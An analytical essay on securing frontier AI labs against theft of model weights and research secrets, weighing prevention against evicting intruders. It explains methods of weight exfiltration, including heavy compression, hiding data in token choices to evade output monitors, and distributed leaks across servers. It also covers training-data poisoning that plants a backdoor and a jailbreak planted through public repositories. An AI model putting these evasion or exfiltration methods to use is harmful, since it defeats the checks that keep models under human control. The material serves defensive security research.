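RAND treats prevention and detection as complements, and warns that extra spending against one kind of attack doesn't make up for gaps elsewhere. A lab with excellent guards but no incident response would fail SL2. The lists give less support to the rest of the case for eviction. RAND's summaries include backups and incident response but not scheduled rebuilds. The draft standard mentions rotation only briefly, in a passage from NIST about rotating the people who approve sensitive actions.

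The lists also don't show where the next dollar should go, because they have no budget. RAND's experts agreed more about which measures to include than about which ones matter most. They disagreed widely about the highest levels. Some thought SL3's measures would stop any attacker, while others said no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. If the second group is right, most spending on prevention above SL4 adds little protection against the strongest attackers, though it may still stop weaker ones.

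### Years of work and slower research

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". Some of the measures might take years to complete, and labs would probably need help from the national security community. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that if American security suddenly depended on protecting AI systems from hostile states, the country would still be years away from being able to protect them.

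Nevo proposes a two- to three-year government programme. It would begin with a feasibility study and small pilot sites that run finished models but don't train new ones. Full-scale secure data centres would follow, owned by the government and costing tens of billions of dollars. Intelligence agencies would also test important AI systems every quarter by attacking them with zero-days, physical break-ins and insiders' credentials. A lab working alone couldn't find out how well its defences hold against an intelligence service, because no commercial testing firm can fully imitate one.

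There is also an economic case for government help, because a lab suffers only part of the harm from a theft and may fall behind its competitors if it spends heavily on security and they don't. Nevo proposes developing the tools now and deciding later whether to use them. Similarly, the task force behind the draft standard wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of choosing to.

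A lab that finishes a model every 60 days will finish about 12 more by the end of 2028. Even if the task force meets its target, those models need some other protection in the meantime.

It is harder to estimate how much these rules would slow research. In an enclave, a researcher who wants to change one line of code has to wait for the lab to test and sign it. Training across several sites may become impractical, because enclaves at different sites can't connect over a network, and any transfer above a set limit has to travel on encrypted drives. If these rules slowed research by 10%, the lab would lose about 36 days of progress a year, twice as much as from six three-day shutdowns for clean rebuilds.

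RAND's experts disagreed most about measures like these. Some insisted that the weights can't be secure unless the lab cuts access, perhaps to a few dozen people or fewer. Others thought this was unnecessary or unworkable. RAND suggests that interfaces that don't allow copying could ease the conflict. The draft standard also allows looser rules outside the enclaves, where AI models can run experiments in confined environments without a full human review of the code.

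The air-gapped network has no public-facing systems, so a lab that sells access to a model over the internet has to run a copy somewhere less isolated. SL5 therefore suits unreleased models best, particularly those that a lab uses to automate its own research. It could keep intruders from getting a model in the months before release, when a stolen copy would give a competitor the biggest lead.

### Is AI making break-ins cheaper?

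AI models are getting better at hacking within months, while labs are planning defences that take years to build. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which runs the simulation, reported that the model finished all the steps in three of its ten attempts.

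By December, two OpenAI models had compromised a much harder network without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated fault stopped the last one, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

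The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had turned off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping hackers, the models faced no defenders, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. A state might get around the safeguards by using a stolen or open-weight model, but the lack of defenders matters a great deal, because a model can set off 50 alarms and still succeed if nobody responds. A test like this can't measure how often a lab's staff would have caught the model first.

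The test is also weaker evidence about first entry than about what follows it. AISI explained earlier in 2026 that its simulated attacks begin once the attacker has access to the network. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model finished in about five hours. The result therefore mainly suggests that internal barriers may hold for far less than the 30 days assumed earlier.

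Another set of tests comes closer to measuring how hard it is to get in. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, describes how it had models look for new flaws in real software and hardware. These are the models' success rates.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

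The success rate on hard targets more than doubled from one model generation to the next, but neither model solved an elite challenge. A well-hardened target was still much harder to break into than an ordinary one, at least for these models.

That may not last. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that models can complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing nearly sixfold a year, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling every eight months, or not quite threefold growth a year. Newer models have already exceeded the February projection.

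### How three people got into OpenAI

Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI is evidence about first entry. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Take Over OpenAI Staff Accounts* (2026), the three researchers used Anthropic's model to combine two flaws and take over employees' accounts on ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026) reports that they needed less than 72 hours.

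That is at most nine days of work in total. Even at $2,000 per researcher per day, the labour would have cost at most $18,000, far below the $1 million assumed earlier for a cheap break-in. At that price, no practical schedule of resets would make attacking unprofitable.

Hacktron then told OpenAI about the flaws, but it isn't clear whether OpenAI had already noticed the intruders. The break-in happened on 25 July, according to Hacktron's account, quoted in Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI was then six days into investigating its own agents' attack on Hugging Face, so its security staff may have been unusually alert, or too busy to notice the break-in.

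The researchers reached code rather than model weights, so the break-in doesn't show that three people could steal a frontier model in three days. But a spy with the same access could have stayed to read the lab's research secrets.

Mandiant found that attackers now tend to exploit a flaw before the software's maker has released a patch, which suggests that the problem is wider than one company. Installing patches quickly doesn't stop those attacks, but it still helps against later ones. RAND gives the example of a breach at the password company LastPass, which began with a flaw on an employee's home computer for which a patch had been available for more than two years.

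A lab can defend against unknown flaws by removing software and connections it doesn't need. RAND calls this reducing the attack surface (everything an attacker could try to break into) and makes it the main theme of SL3. It quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd's remark that, against a persistent attacker, "the attack surface is the vulnerability". Removing a program protects the lab from any flaws in it, even if AI lets attackers find flaws ten times faster.

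### AI can fix flaws too

A lab can use the same models to attack itself. At $168 a run, a weekly test like AISI's would cost less than $9,000 a year, though preparing the test and fixing what it finds would cost much more. The lab has an advantage over outsiders because it can search its own source code for flaws before deploying it.

In the earlier example, weekly testing took about 19 years to find every hole. By Majumdar and Chavan's formula, that would fall to 2.7 years if AI made it possible to test every day. If each round also had a 10% chance of finding each hole, instead of 1%, the work would take about three months.

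But the lab has to find each flaw before an attacker does. Suppose there are ten serious flaws and the lab searches nine times as fast as the attacker. It then has a 90% chance of finding any given flaw first, but only a 35% chance of finding all ten first. To raise that to 90%, it would have to search about 95 times as fast. A lead that large is plausible only if the lab does most of its searching before attackers can get at the system.

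Frontier labs are better placed than most companies to get such a lead, because they can use their strongest models before anyone else. The lead is probably short. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from an American think tank, says that by most assessments China will develop models with similar hacking skills in slightly less than a year, if it doesn't have them already. AISI found that open-weight models trailed frontier models in hacking by six to ten months in 2025 and that the gap had since narrowed, though it warned that open-weight developers might not match the latest jumps as quickly.

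Labs also have to fix the flaws they find. Nevo expects attackers to adopt new AI tools faster than defenders, who have to evaluate a tool, get approval and install it on critical systems without breaking them. Leading labs can have codebases of up to billions of lines, according to Nevo, and they depend on network devices and programs that only the maker can fix. Temporary measures may help while labs wait for a fix. The Hacker News mentions Shirudo, a tool for checking whether such a measure blocks attacks on a known flaw without blocking legitimate users.

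Basic hardening can make detection easier even when it doesn't stop states. Suppose 100 criminals and one state break into a lab in a year, and its investigators have time to examine 20 intrusions thoroughly. If they can't tell in advance which intrusion is the state's, they have about a 20% chance of examining it. If hardening keeps out 90 of the criminals, they can examine all 11 remaining intrusions. Someone who wants to put detection first should therefore still want hardening up to about SL3, a level that OpenAI and Anthropic have barely reached.

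This benefit shrinks if AI turns weak attackers into strong ones. A criminal who rents a good model may get past defences that would have stopped the same person in 2024, so the lab would have to keep improving its defences just to have as few alarms as before.

### Which effect is stronger?

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) considers separately how AI would affect each argument for an advantage to attackers or defenders. This is better than asking which side has the advantage overall, because the answer probably differs between parts of a lab.

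An ordinary office network, with its email, laptops, outside software and constantly changing code, is probably getting easier to break into. Hacktron got into this kind of network, and a lab can't shrink one very far without stopping work. A weight enclave runs little software, changes slowly and accepts only signed code, so a lab could have AI check all of its code repeatedly before any attacker sees it. Better AI might therefore make a well-built enclave harder to break into, even as the office network gets easier.

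In the two-state model, prevention becomes slightly more valuable relative to eviction when break-ins become more frequent. If AI doubles the rate of break-ins, a 1% cut in the entry rate does about 1.6 times as much good as a 1% cut in how long intruders stay, up from 1.5 times. The case for moving money to eviction therefore depends on prevention also becoming more expensive, which seems likely for the office network but much less so for the enclave.

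AI hacking tools have less effect on how hard it is to recruit an employee. If labs build good enclaves, intelligence services will probably put more effort into recruiting the few people who can enter them, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can do enough to counter such recruitment.

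## What if the first theft is the one that matters?

Removing an intruder doesn't recover what the intruder has already copied. If the first theft does most of the harm, a lab that removes intruders after two weeks is hardly better off than one that takes a year, and the money should go to preventing that theft. How much of the harm comes from the first theft depends on what the intruder takes.

### A model that can do something terrible

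Nevo worried mainly that a stolen model would be misused. He told Rodriguez and Harris that he was particularly concerned about biology, because he thought no other technology could currently kill as many people. A model that can help a terrorist group make a pathogen in 2027 can still do so in 2029, whatever the lab has built since.

Besides escaping the lab's monitoring, a thief can train away a model's refusals of dangerous requests. Nevo says people learned this from Meta's Llama model, which leaked in 2023. The leak did little damage, since Meta was already giving the model to almost anyone who asked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that a thief doesn't face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that make companies careful.

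A state intelligence service probably doesn't want to start a pandemic, which could reach its own population. The bigger danger may be that it loses the weights to somebody else. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA, and North Korean hackers used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. If the NSA couldn't keep its own tools secret, a lab shouldn't count on a foreign service to keep a stolen model secure.

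This kind of loss is mostly a one-off, because a group that already has one sufficiently dangerous model gains much less from a second. That favours keeping intruders out over evicting them sooner. In the two-state model, if a copy stays dangerous for two years, a 1% cut in the entry rate does nearly four times as much good as a 1% cut in the length of stay. The ratio was only 1.5 when a copy stayed useful for 120 days.

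Evicting intruders still matters before the dangerous model exists, because even an intruder who has been inside for a year can't have copied a model that the lab will finish next month. Open-weight models also catch up within months, so a theft may only make the danger arrive sooner, unless open-weight developers manage to leave the dangerous abilities out.

### A model that speeds up the thief's research

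*AI Security Priorities* warns that an adversary who stole weights could erase years of technological advantage and worsen the race between countries. "Years" is probably an overestimate, given how quickly open-weight models catch up. But if the stolen model does AI research, the thief keeps the progress made with it even after the model goes out of date.

Suppose that a thief would normally advance at the same pace as the lab, some months behind. A stolen model makes the thief's research 50% faster until the thief can build one just as good. A thief who is 12 months behind then reaches the stolen model's level in eight months instead of 12, which is a gain of four months. If the thief stays in the lab's network and copies each new model, the faster pace lasts longer:

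months gained = (months behind + months inside) × (1 − 1 ÷ speed-up).

With a speed-up of 1.5, the last factor is one-third. The table shows the gain in months.

| How far behind the thief is | Takes one copy | Stays 4 months | Stays 13 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.3 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| 12 months | 4.0 | 5.3 | 8.3 |
| 24 months | 8.0 | 9.3 | 12.3 |

A thief who is two years behind the lab gets most of the benefit from the first copy, but one who is only four months behind gains more by staying in the lab's network. A state with plenty of computing power and the latest open-weight models is probably closer to four months behind, so eviction is the better priority against it for now.

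The formula leaves out whatever happens after the thief has matched the last stolen model. If AI did nearly all the research by then, the thief's own models could keep up the faster pace, and a single stolen copy might be enough to close the gap permanently. A lab that is close to building a model that can do nearly all the research should treat it like one that can help make a pathogen.

### A discovery that fits on a few pages

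On 2 December 2026 the NSA told the operators of America's most sensitive government systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. One new reason was that AI companies had told the government about discoveries that affect the security of some encryption in use today.

Three days later, Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, and the post-quantum standards don't have them. The companies have restricted access to the findings and aren't publishing their methods.

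Accounts differ on how far the work has gone. Mehta, relaying the Financial Times, writes that US officials say both companies had developed software capable of breaking certain encryption standards. But VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the labs haven't cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. The second account fits better with a joint statement by the NSA and two other agencies, which said that the advances didn't pose an "immediate and widespread threat".

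According to VandeHei, one fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the work. The Trump administration asked the labs to pause it, but it isn't clear whether all of them did.

A mathematical method can be short enough to photograph, so an intruder may need only a few minutes with the right document. After that, the intruder gains nothing by staying unless the lab discovers something else. Eviction is then almost useless, and a cap on outgoing data wouldn't help much either.

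The theft could also expose old secrets. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to the new encryption standards in the first half of 2027, but the move won't protect messages that a foreign service recorded before then.

The first theft might also weaken later evictions. The NSA warns that the signature methods that devices use to check their firmware can be hard to update. A thief who could forge those signatures could install tampered firmware that passed the checks a clean rebuild relies on. The NSA doesn't say whether the new discoveries make this possible.

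The main reason to worry less about the first theft is that rivals may find the same weaknesses themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies have an interest in making this argument because the government had asked them to pause. Still, two labs found weaknesses separately, which is decent evidence that a third could. If so, a thief saves only the time it would have taken to find them independently.

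Even so, this is the clearest case for prevention, though much of that prevention happens inside the lab. Limiting the finding to a handful of people on an isolated system probably protects it better than improving the firewall around the whole company.

### Ideas that leak in conversation

Most research secrets are less dramatic than a way to break encryption, but a lab has many more of them. RAND studied how to protect them in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), drawing on a workshop and interviews with 20 experts. The report lists 44 attack vectors, or ways to steal a secret, in nine categories. They range from unpatched software and bribery to an armed break-in.

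Most of the 44 routes also apply to model weights. Six are specific to ideas, including looking over someone's shoulder, getting secrets out of former employees, and steering a conversation until a researcher says too much. The experts were most worried about human spying. They thought even amateurs could use several routes, such as exposed passwords, because those depend mainly on mistakes by the lab.

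Important ideas aren't necessarily harder to steal. Workshop participants said that a breakthrough such as the transformer's attention mechanism, which modern language models rely on, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. That kind of leak wouldn't set off a network alarm, and the lab would have no intruder to evict.

A thief can run stolen model weights immediately, while a stolen idea is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. But a thief who has these can apply the idea to every model they train. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's ratings to make a model more helpful. A rival who had learned it before its inventors published it could have improved each of their own models from then on.

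An intruder can steal each idea only once, and some ideas are valuable for only weeks before others discover or replace them. But the lab's researchers keep having new ideas, so the total loss grows the longer the intruder stays. If better methods keep halving the computing needed for a given result every eight months, a thief who started a year behind and learned everything at once would need about 35% of the computing they needed before the theft. After another year inside, they would need about 12.5% of that original amount. Real intruders can't read all of a lab's work on the first day, so even more of their gain comes from staying.

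That favours eviction, and RAND's list for stopping standard state operations includes some of the measures that prioritising eviction would require, such as duty rotation, mandatory holidays and replacing hardware at fixed intervals. None of these appeared in RAND's summaries for protecting weights.

RAND's main recommendation, though, is compartmentalisation, which means dividing the research so that each person knows only part of it. If a lab split its secrets equally among ten compartments, a spy confined to one would get a tenth of them on arrival and a tenth of the new ones afterwards. This reduces the first loss and the later ones by the same proportion. But researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas. At RAND's highest level, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, which would severely restrict an AI lab.

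### A change that stays behind

An intruder can also leave something in the lab. *AI Integrity* describes a hypothetical operation in 2028 that goes like this:

1. Chinese intelligence steals the login details of several engineers who work on training data.
2. It uses their access to learn how the lab filters that data.
3. It fills public code repositories with material that it knows will pass the filters.
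4. The lab trains its next coding model on the material. The model then adds subtle flaws to software when it detects that it is working on American code.
5. The lab discovers the problem nine months after release, when millions of engineers have been using the model.

Once the intruders understand the filters, they can poison the lab's data through the public internet without altering a file inside the lab. The poisoned data would still arrive even if the lab evicted them and rebuilt every server.

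Parts of this have already happened. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that went into the training of DeepSeek's R1 model, and could then use it to get past the model's safeguards. Anthropic researchers found that 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and that the number needed didn't rise much with model size. But those models were much smaller than frontier ones, and a simple backdoor is easier to create than a model that quietly sabotages only American code.

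The harm from sabotage grows with how long people use the altered model and depends much less on how long the intruder stays. If the lab reuses its data, later models will learn from it too. At one model every 60 days, a change that went unnoticed for nine months could affect four or five models.

Ordinary eviction therefore does little once the change is in place, but a stronger perimeter wouldn't keep out poisoned public data either. *AI Integrity* recommends recording where training data came from, filtering it, testing finished models for hidden behaviour, and monitoring models in use. These measures are closer to detection than to prevention, but the lab searches its data and models instead of its network. Sabotage is also partly reversible, because a lab that finds the change can withdraw the model and train a clean one, whereas it can't take back stolen weights.

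### Does a single theft have to be so harmful?

Someone who steals a model still needs computing power to run it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that the largest open-weight models require so much computing power and expertise to run and adapt that the risk of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced groups. The same should be true of stolen models.

If each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, running a two-terabyte model takes at least four eight-chip servers, which would cost roughly $1.1 million at the $280,000 per server estimated for Colossus. That cost would deter many terrorist groups, although some could rent the servers. An intelligence service could easily afford them. Research would take more computing, because the thief would also have to run experiments and train new models. Breaking encryption may also take a great deal of computing. The reply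 is therefore strongest against small groups and weakest against a state that wants to use one model for one attack.

Finding a theft quickly also lets other people limit the harm, as the CIA did by withdrawing officers from Beijing after the OPM thefts. A lab that noticed a theft after 14 days instead of 122 would give everyone else 108 more days to prepare. Banks could use that time to replace vulnerable encryption, and companies that make DNA to order could check their customers more strictly. Some spending on detection is therefore worthwhile even when eviction comes too late, provided the lab's logs are good enough to show what the intruder took. The warning helps less if the thief acts within days, or if there is no defence to prepare.

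If Ladish is right that states have already stolen weights or other crucial secrets from AI companies, it is too late to prevent the first theft. But labs can still protect their next models, which may be much more dangerous. A thief who had copied GPT-5.6 Sol and kept a foothold in OpenAI until GPT-6.2 Astra was ready would have gained a model far better at hacking.

### When is each side right?

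The answer depends on how much of the total harm comes from copies made after the first. Suppose an intruder copies the current model on arrival and a new one every 60 days. The table shows the later copies' share of the harm.

| Harm from the first copy | Stay of 122 days | Stay of 393 days |
|---|---|---|
| Same as each later copy | 67% | 87% |
| 10 times each later copy | 17% | 40% |
| 100 times each later copy | 2% | 6% |

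Cutting break-ins by 1% prevents 1% of all the harm, while cutting the length of stays by 1% prevents only 1% of the later harm. Eviction is therefore the better way to spend money if the cost of 1% shorter stays, divided by the cost of 1% fewer break-ins, is below the share in the table. With 393-day stays and a first copy ten times as harmful as the rest, 1% shorter stays have to cost less than 40% as much as 1% fewer break-ins. If the first copy is 100 times as harmful, they have to cost less than 6% as much.

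Eviction is the right priority when intruders stay for many months and mainly use what they steal to keep up with the lab. If one stolen model or discovery could do irreparable harm by itself and the thief has the means to use it, prevention matters more, unless the lab can remove the intruder before they finish copying. Whether it can depends on how long the copying takes.

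## Can limits on outgoing data make an intrusion yield little?

A lab that fails to keep an intruder out can still keep its weights if copying them takes longer than finding the intruder. An egress limit buys time by capping how much data can leave the network each day. The time a thief needs is

days to copy = size of the file ÷ (daily limit × share of the limit the thief can use).

Copying a two-terabyte model at one gigabyte per second takes 33 minutes. If only 100 gigabytes a day can leave the network, copying the model takes at least 20 days. The lab then has those 20 days, the protection time in Schwartau's rule, to detect the intruder and cut the connection.

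### How low can the limit go?

A lab that sells access to a model has to send out the model's answers, so it can't set its limit on outgoing data below its customers' traffic. According to *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in early 2024 that the company generated about 100 billion words a day. At six characters a word, that is about 600 gigabytes a day. The table shows how long a thief would need if they could use the whole limit.

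| Model size | 10 GB a day | 600 GB a day | 6,000 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 TB | 50 days | 20 hours | 2 hours |
| 2 TB | 200 days | 3 days | 8 hours |
| 10 TB | 1,000 days | 17 days | 40 hours |

A thief who used the whole limit would leave no room for customers' answers, so somebody would notice quickly. Using only 1% of the limit makes each theft take 100 times as long, or about 11 months for the two-terabyte model under a limit of 600 gigabytes a day.

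Ryan Greenblatt proposed limits on outgoing data in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024). He predicted that a lab's most powerful model would send out at most a few orders of magnitude more data over its lifetime than its own size. A thief who can hide stolen data in 1% of the traffic would need 60 days to copy a model that sends out 100 times its size in that period, but only six days if the model sends out 1,000 times its size. A small model with many customers is therefore the hardest to protect this way. Greenblatt also suggested compressing answers before they leave, which would let the lab lower the limit by the same proportion. If compression shrank the text to a quarter of its size, the limit could be a quarter as high.

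Egress limits work best before a model is released, because it has no customers yet and the limit can be far lower. If staff need only ten gigabytes a day from the protected network and the limit is set at that amount, even a thief who used all of it would take 200 days to copy two terabytes.

The limit has to cover everything that leaves the lab. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a thief who compromises 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. If each server could send one gigabyte a day, the thief could take a two-terabyte model in about five hours. Anthropic's models run on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as its own service, so a thief could take a different part from each. The lab also has to move weights between sites, and an intruder who could use the exemption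 for those transfers could bypass the limit.

### Shrinking the weights first

A thief can also make the file smaller. Developers often compress models to run them more cheaply, but they need the compressed version to work immediately, so they usually stop at about a fourfold reduction. Brown and colleagues realised that a thief could compress much further and repair the damage after the theft.

A model's weights typically take up 16 bits each. The compression method splits them into small groups and replaces each group with a reference to the closest match in a shared list of patterns. It then compresses the remaining errors in the same way, for up to four rounds. After the theft, the thief rebuilds an approximate model and trains it on ordinary text until its performance recovers.

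Brown and colleagues tested this on two small open-weight models. The scores are percentages on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gets about 25%.

| Model | Bits per weight | Reduction in size | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | | 70.5 |
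| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5 |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 points when compressed to 1.15 bits per weight, which Brown and colleagues round to 16-fold compression. When an existing method compressed it to that size, it did no better than guessing. The repair took one billion tokens of training, about 0.01% of the number used to train the model originally.

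The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at 11-fold compression. It got only a twentieth as much repair training, which may explain the difference. A multiple-choice test could also miss damage to harder skills, such as writing software for hours without a mistake.

Brown and colleagues claim that thieves could compress a model's weights 16-fold to 100-fold with little loss. Their evidence for the upper end is that Llama-3-70B's weights stayed close to the originals even at 160-fold compression, but they didn't test whether the compressed model still worked. Larger models seemed easier to compress by this measure, so 16-fold is plausible for a frontier model, but 100-fold is still a guess. If the lab already stores its weights at four bits each, shrinking them to 1.15 bits makes the file only about 3.5 times smaller.

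#### From months to days

Brown and colleagues estimated transfer times for a hypothetical thief who controls a lab's servers and hides the weights in answers to 200,000 fake accounts, 0.2% of the lab's users. A tenth of each answer carries stolen data. The model has 1.8 trillion weights, which take up 3.6 terabytes before the thief compresses them 32-fold.

The table gives the resulting times. The last two columns show the chance that an intruder finishes before being detected, assuming intruders go undetected for a median of 122 days, as in Mandiant's espionage cases.

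| What each user gets in a day | Full copy | Compressed copy | Chance of finishing full copy | Chance of finishing compressed copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days | Almost none | 34% |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 4 days | 51% | 98% |
| Text, image and 30 minutes of voice | 6 days | 4 hours | 97% | Over 99% |

Brown and colleagues were more pessimistic, assuming a 0.1% chance of detection each day, which gives the thief an 83% chance of finishing the compressed text-only copy. Neither figure accounts for the theft itself making the intruder easier to spot. Compressing terabytes on the lab's servers takes a lot of computing, and running 200,000 fake accounts gives the lab many chances to notice something odd.

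The time needed to steal the weights falls from months to days when the servers also send images. A lab can avoid much of this drop by generating images and speech on separate machines, so that the servers holding the language model's weights send only text. A thief who needed 188 days would finish about three model generations late, which would make the theft pointless for most competitors but not for someone who wanted the model for an attack.

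#### Three defences

Brown and colleagues also tested ways to protect the weights themselves. One was to train a model so that its weights were harder to compress, but this made the compressed file only 3% to 10% larger.

The second defence regularly rotates the weights, which changes their values but not the model's answers. Pieces stolen before and after a rotation should not fit together. But a standard matrix calculation can undo much of the rotation. Brown and colleagues recovered a working layer easily, although recovering the whole model at once was much harder.

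Their favourite was a watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that records when and where the lab made each copy. Adding it to one layer took a tenth of a second, and it survived further training. They didn't test it against someone trying to remove it, and heavy compression might damage it. The watermark could show investigators which site to search for an intruder, but it doesn't stop a theft. Investigators would also need to get hold of the stolen weights, which a foreign intelligence service would keep to itself.

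### Checking the model's answers

Hiding data in text means changing some of the words. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the server then draws one using a seed, a starting value that makes the draw repeatable. An intruder who controls the server could instead choose between two plausible tokens, one representing a 0 and the other a 1, and the answer would still read naturally.

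Rinberg and colleagues proposed rerunning a random sample of answers on a trusted server with the same model and seed. The two servers should produce the same tokens, so a difference may be a sign of hidden data. But chips round numbers slightly differently, so honest servers sometimes disagree when two tokens are almost tied. A careful thief can hide data among those disagreements.

The method left less than 0.5% of the outgoing traffic usable for hidden data on a model with 30 billion weights. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days with the method, instead of about one. A thief who first shrank the weights 16-fold would need 13 days if they could receive all of the lab's traffic, but about 17 years if they could receive 0.2% of it.

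False alarms could make the checks hard to use. Rinberg and colleagues give the false-alarm rate as below 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. If these are rates per token, a lab that checked a billion tokens a day could get up to ten million false alarms a day at the higher rate and 100,000 at the lower.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, designed a test that accumulates weak evidence over many answers. It compares the rate of changed tokens where the choice wasn't close with the rate in honest answers. The lab can run the test indefinitely with at most a 1% chance of ever getting a false alarm, provided its traffic and servers stay much as they were at setup.

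The new test detected every simulated leak by a thief who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tried a simple version of the 2025 rule that raised an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous. That version missed all of those leaks and flagged every stream of honest answers.

A thief who knows the seed can change only the near-ties. On one model, the new test never detected such a thief within 250 answers, even at the fastest rate tested, about 0.03 bits per token. That rate is much too slow for stealing weights, but at the experiment's average answer length it could send a 256-bit encryption key in about 30 answers.

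The checks also work only if the intruder hasn't reached certain other parts of the lab. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the trusted server and the logs are secure, that the intruder can't predict which answers the lab will check, and that the data has no other way out, such as an engineer's laptop. The lab should therefore run the checking server separately, with different administrators. Keri Warr of Anthropic worked on both papers, but output checking isn't among the notable controls the company has published.

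### Other barriers around the weights

Confidential computing can keep the weights encrypted until they are inside a protected part of a chip. The lab's key server releases the decryption key only after remote attestation confirms that the chip is running approved software. A thief who copies the storage drive or controls the rest of the machine gets only encrypted data.

Attestation can fail, as it did on AMD's EPYC Milan processor. A thief with the root secret could get the key server to release the key to a machine the thief controlled. The approved software is another weak point because it has to read the weights and communicate with customers. An intruder who took over that software would already be inside the protected area, and the main remaining obstacles would be the egress limit and output checks.

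A lab can also allow only a few approved programs to access the weights. This blocks ordinary malware, but an intruder may misuse a program on the list. If the list includes Python, for example, the intruder can write a script that copies the weights. The list also fails if an approved program is tampered with while it is being built, as SolarWinds' update was.

#### Separate keys and teams for each model

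Separating models from each other is meant to limit what an intruder who stays can steal. If each new model has its own keys, machines and staff, access to the current one doesn't automatically give access to the next. Suppose an intruder copies the first model and then has the same chance of reaching each later one. For a lab that finishes a model every 60 days, the average number stolen is as follows.

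| Chance of reaching each later model | Stay of 122 days | Stay of 393 days |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no separation) | 3.0 | 7.6 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| 10% | 1.2 | 1.7 |

With strong separation, an intruder who stays for more than a year takes fewer models than one who stays for four months without it. Separation can therefore provide much of the benefit of faster eviction, although it doesn't protect the first model.

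Dividing access to models among employees also limits what insiders can steal. In Nevo's example, each of 50 employees has a 2% chance of stealing the weights they can read. If all 50 can read five models, the expected loss is 3.2 models. If the lab divides them into five teams of ten, each with access to one model, the expected loss falls to 0.9. This works only if ten people are enough to do the work on each model, because hiring a separate team of 50 for each would leave every model as exposed as before.

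The separation may be weaker than it looks. If all the models share a login system, an intruder who controls it can create an account with access to each of them. Shared build machines cause a similar problem. Researchers also carry code and methods from one model to the next, and a lab that stopped this would probably slow its own progress.

### What labs say they have in place

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists ten notable controls on the company's model weights. Limits on outgoing data slow large transfers, and a second employee has to approve requests for access to the weights. Cloud storage rules prevent anyone from writing weights to locations outside the company's control. Other measures include hardware security keys, approved devices, separate networks and central monitoring. Administrators with privileged cloud access have to log in again every hour, and sensitive systems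 reject requests from unapproved locations even if the password is correct.

These controls address many of the routes a thief might use, but the list has gaps. Anthropic describes the approved-software rule as covering employees' devices, and doesn't say whether it also covers the servers that hold the weights. Anthropic also doesn't mention confidential computing or separate keys for each model, although it redacted some details and may have controls it didn't list.

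A blog commentary on the company's next report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists the same ten controls and says Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them. Hiding weaknesses from attackers is sensible, but the redactions also keep outsiders from judging how well the controls work. The commentary adds that Anthropic expects the job to get harder as it uses more computing providers with uneven security.

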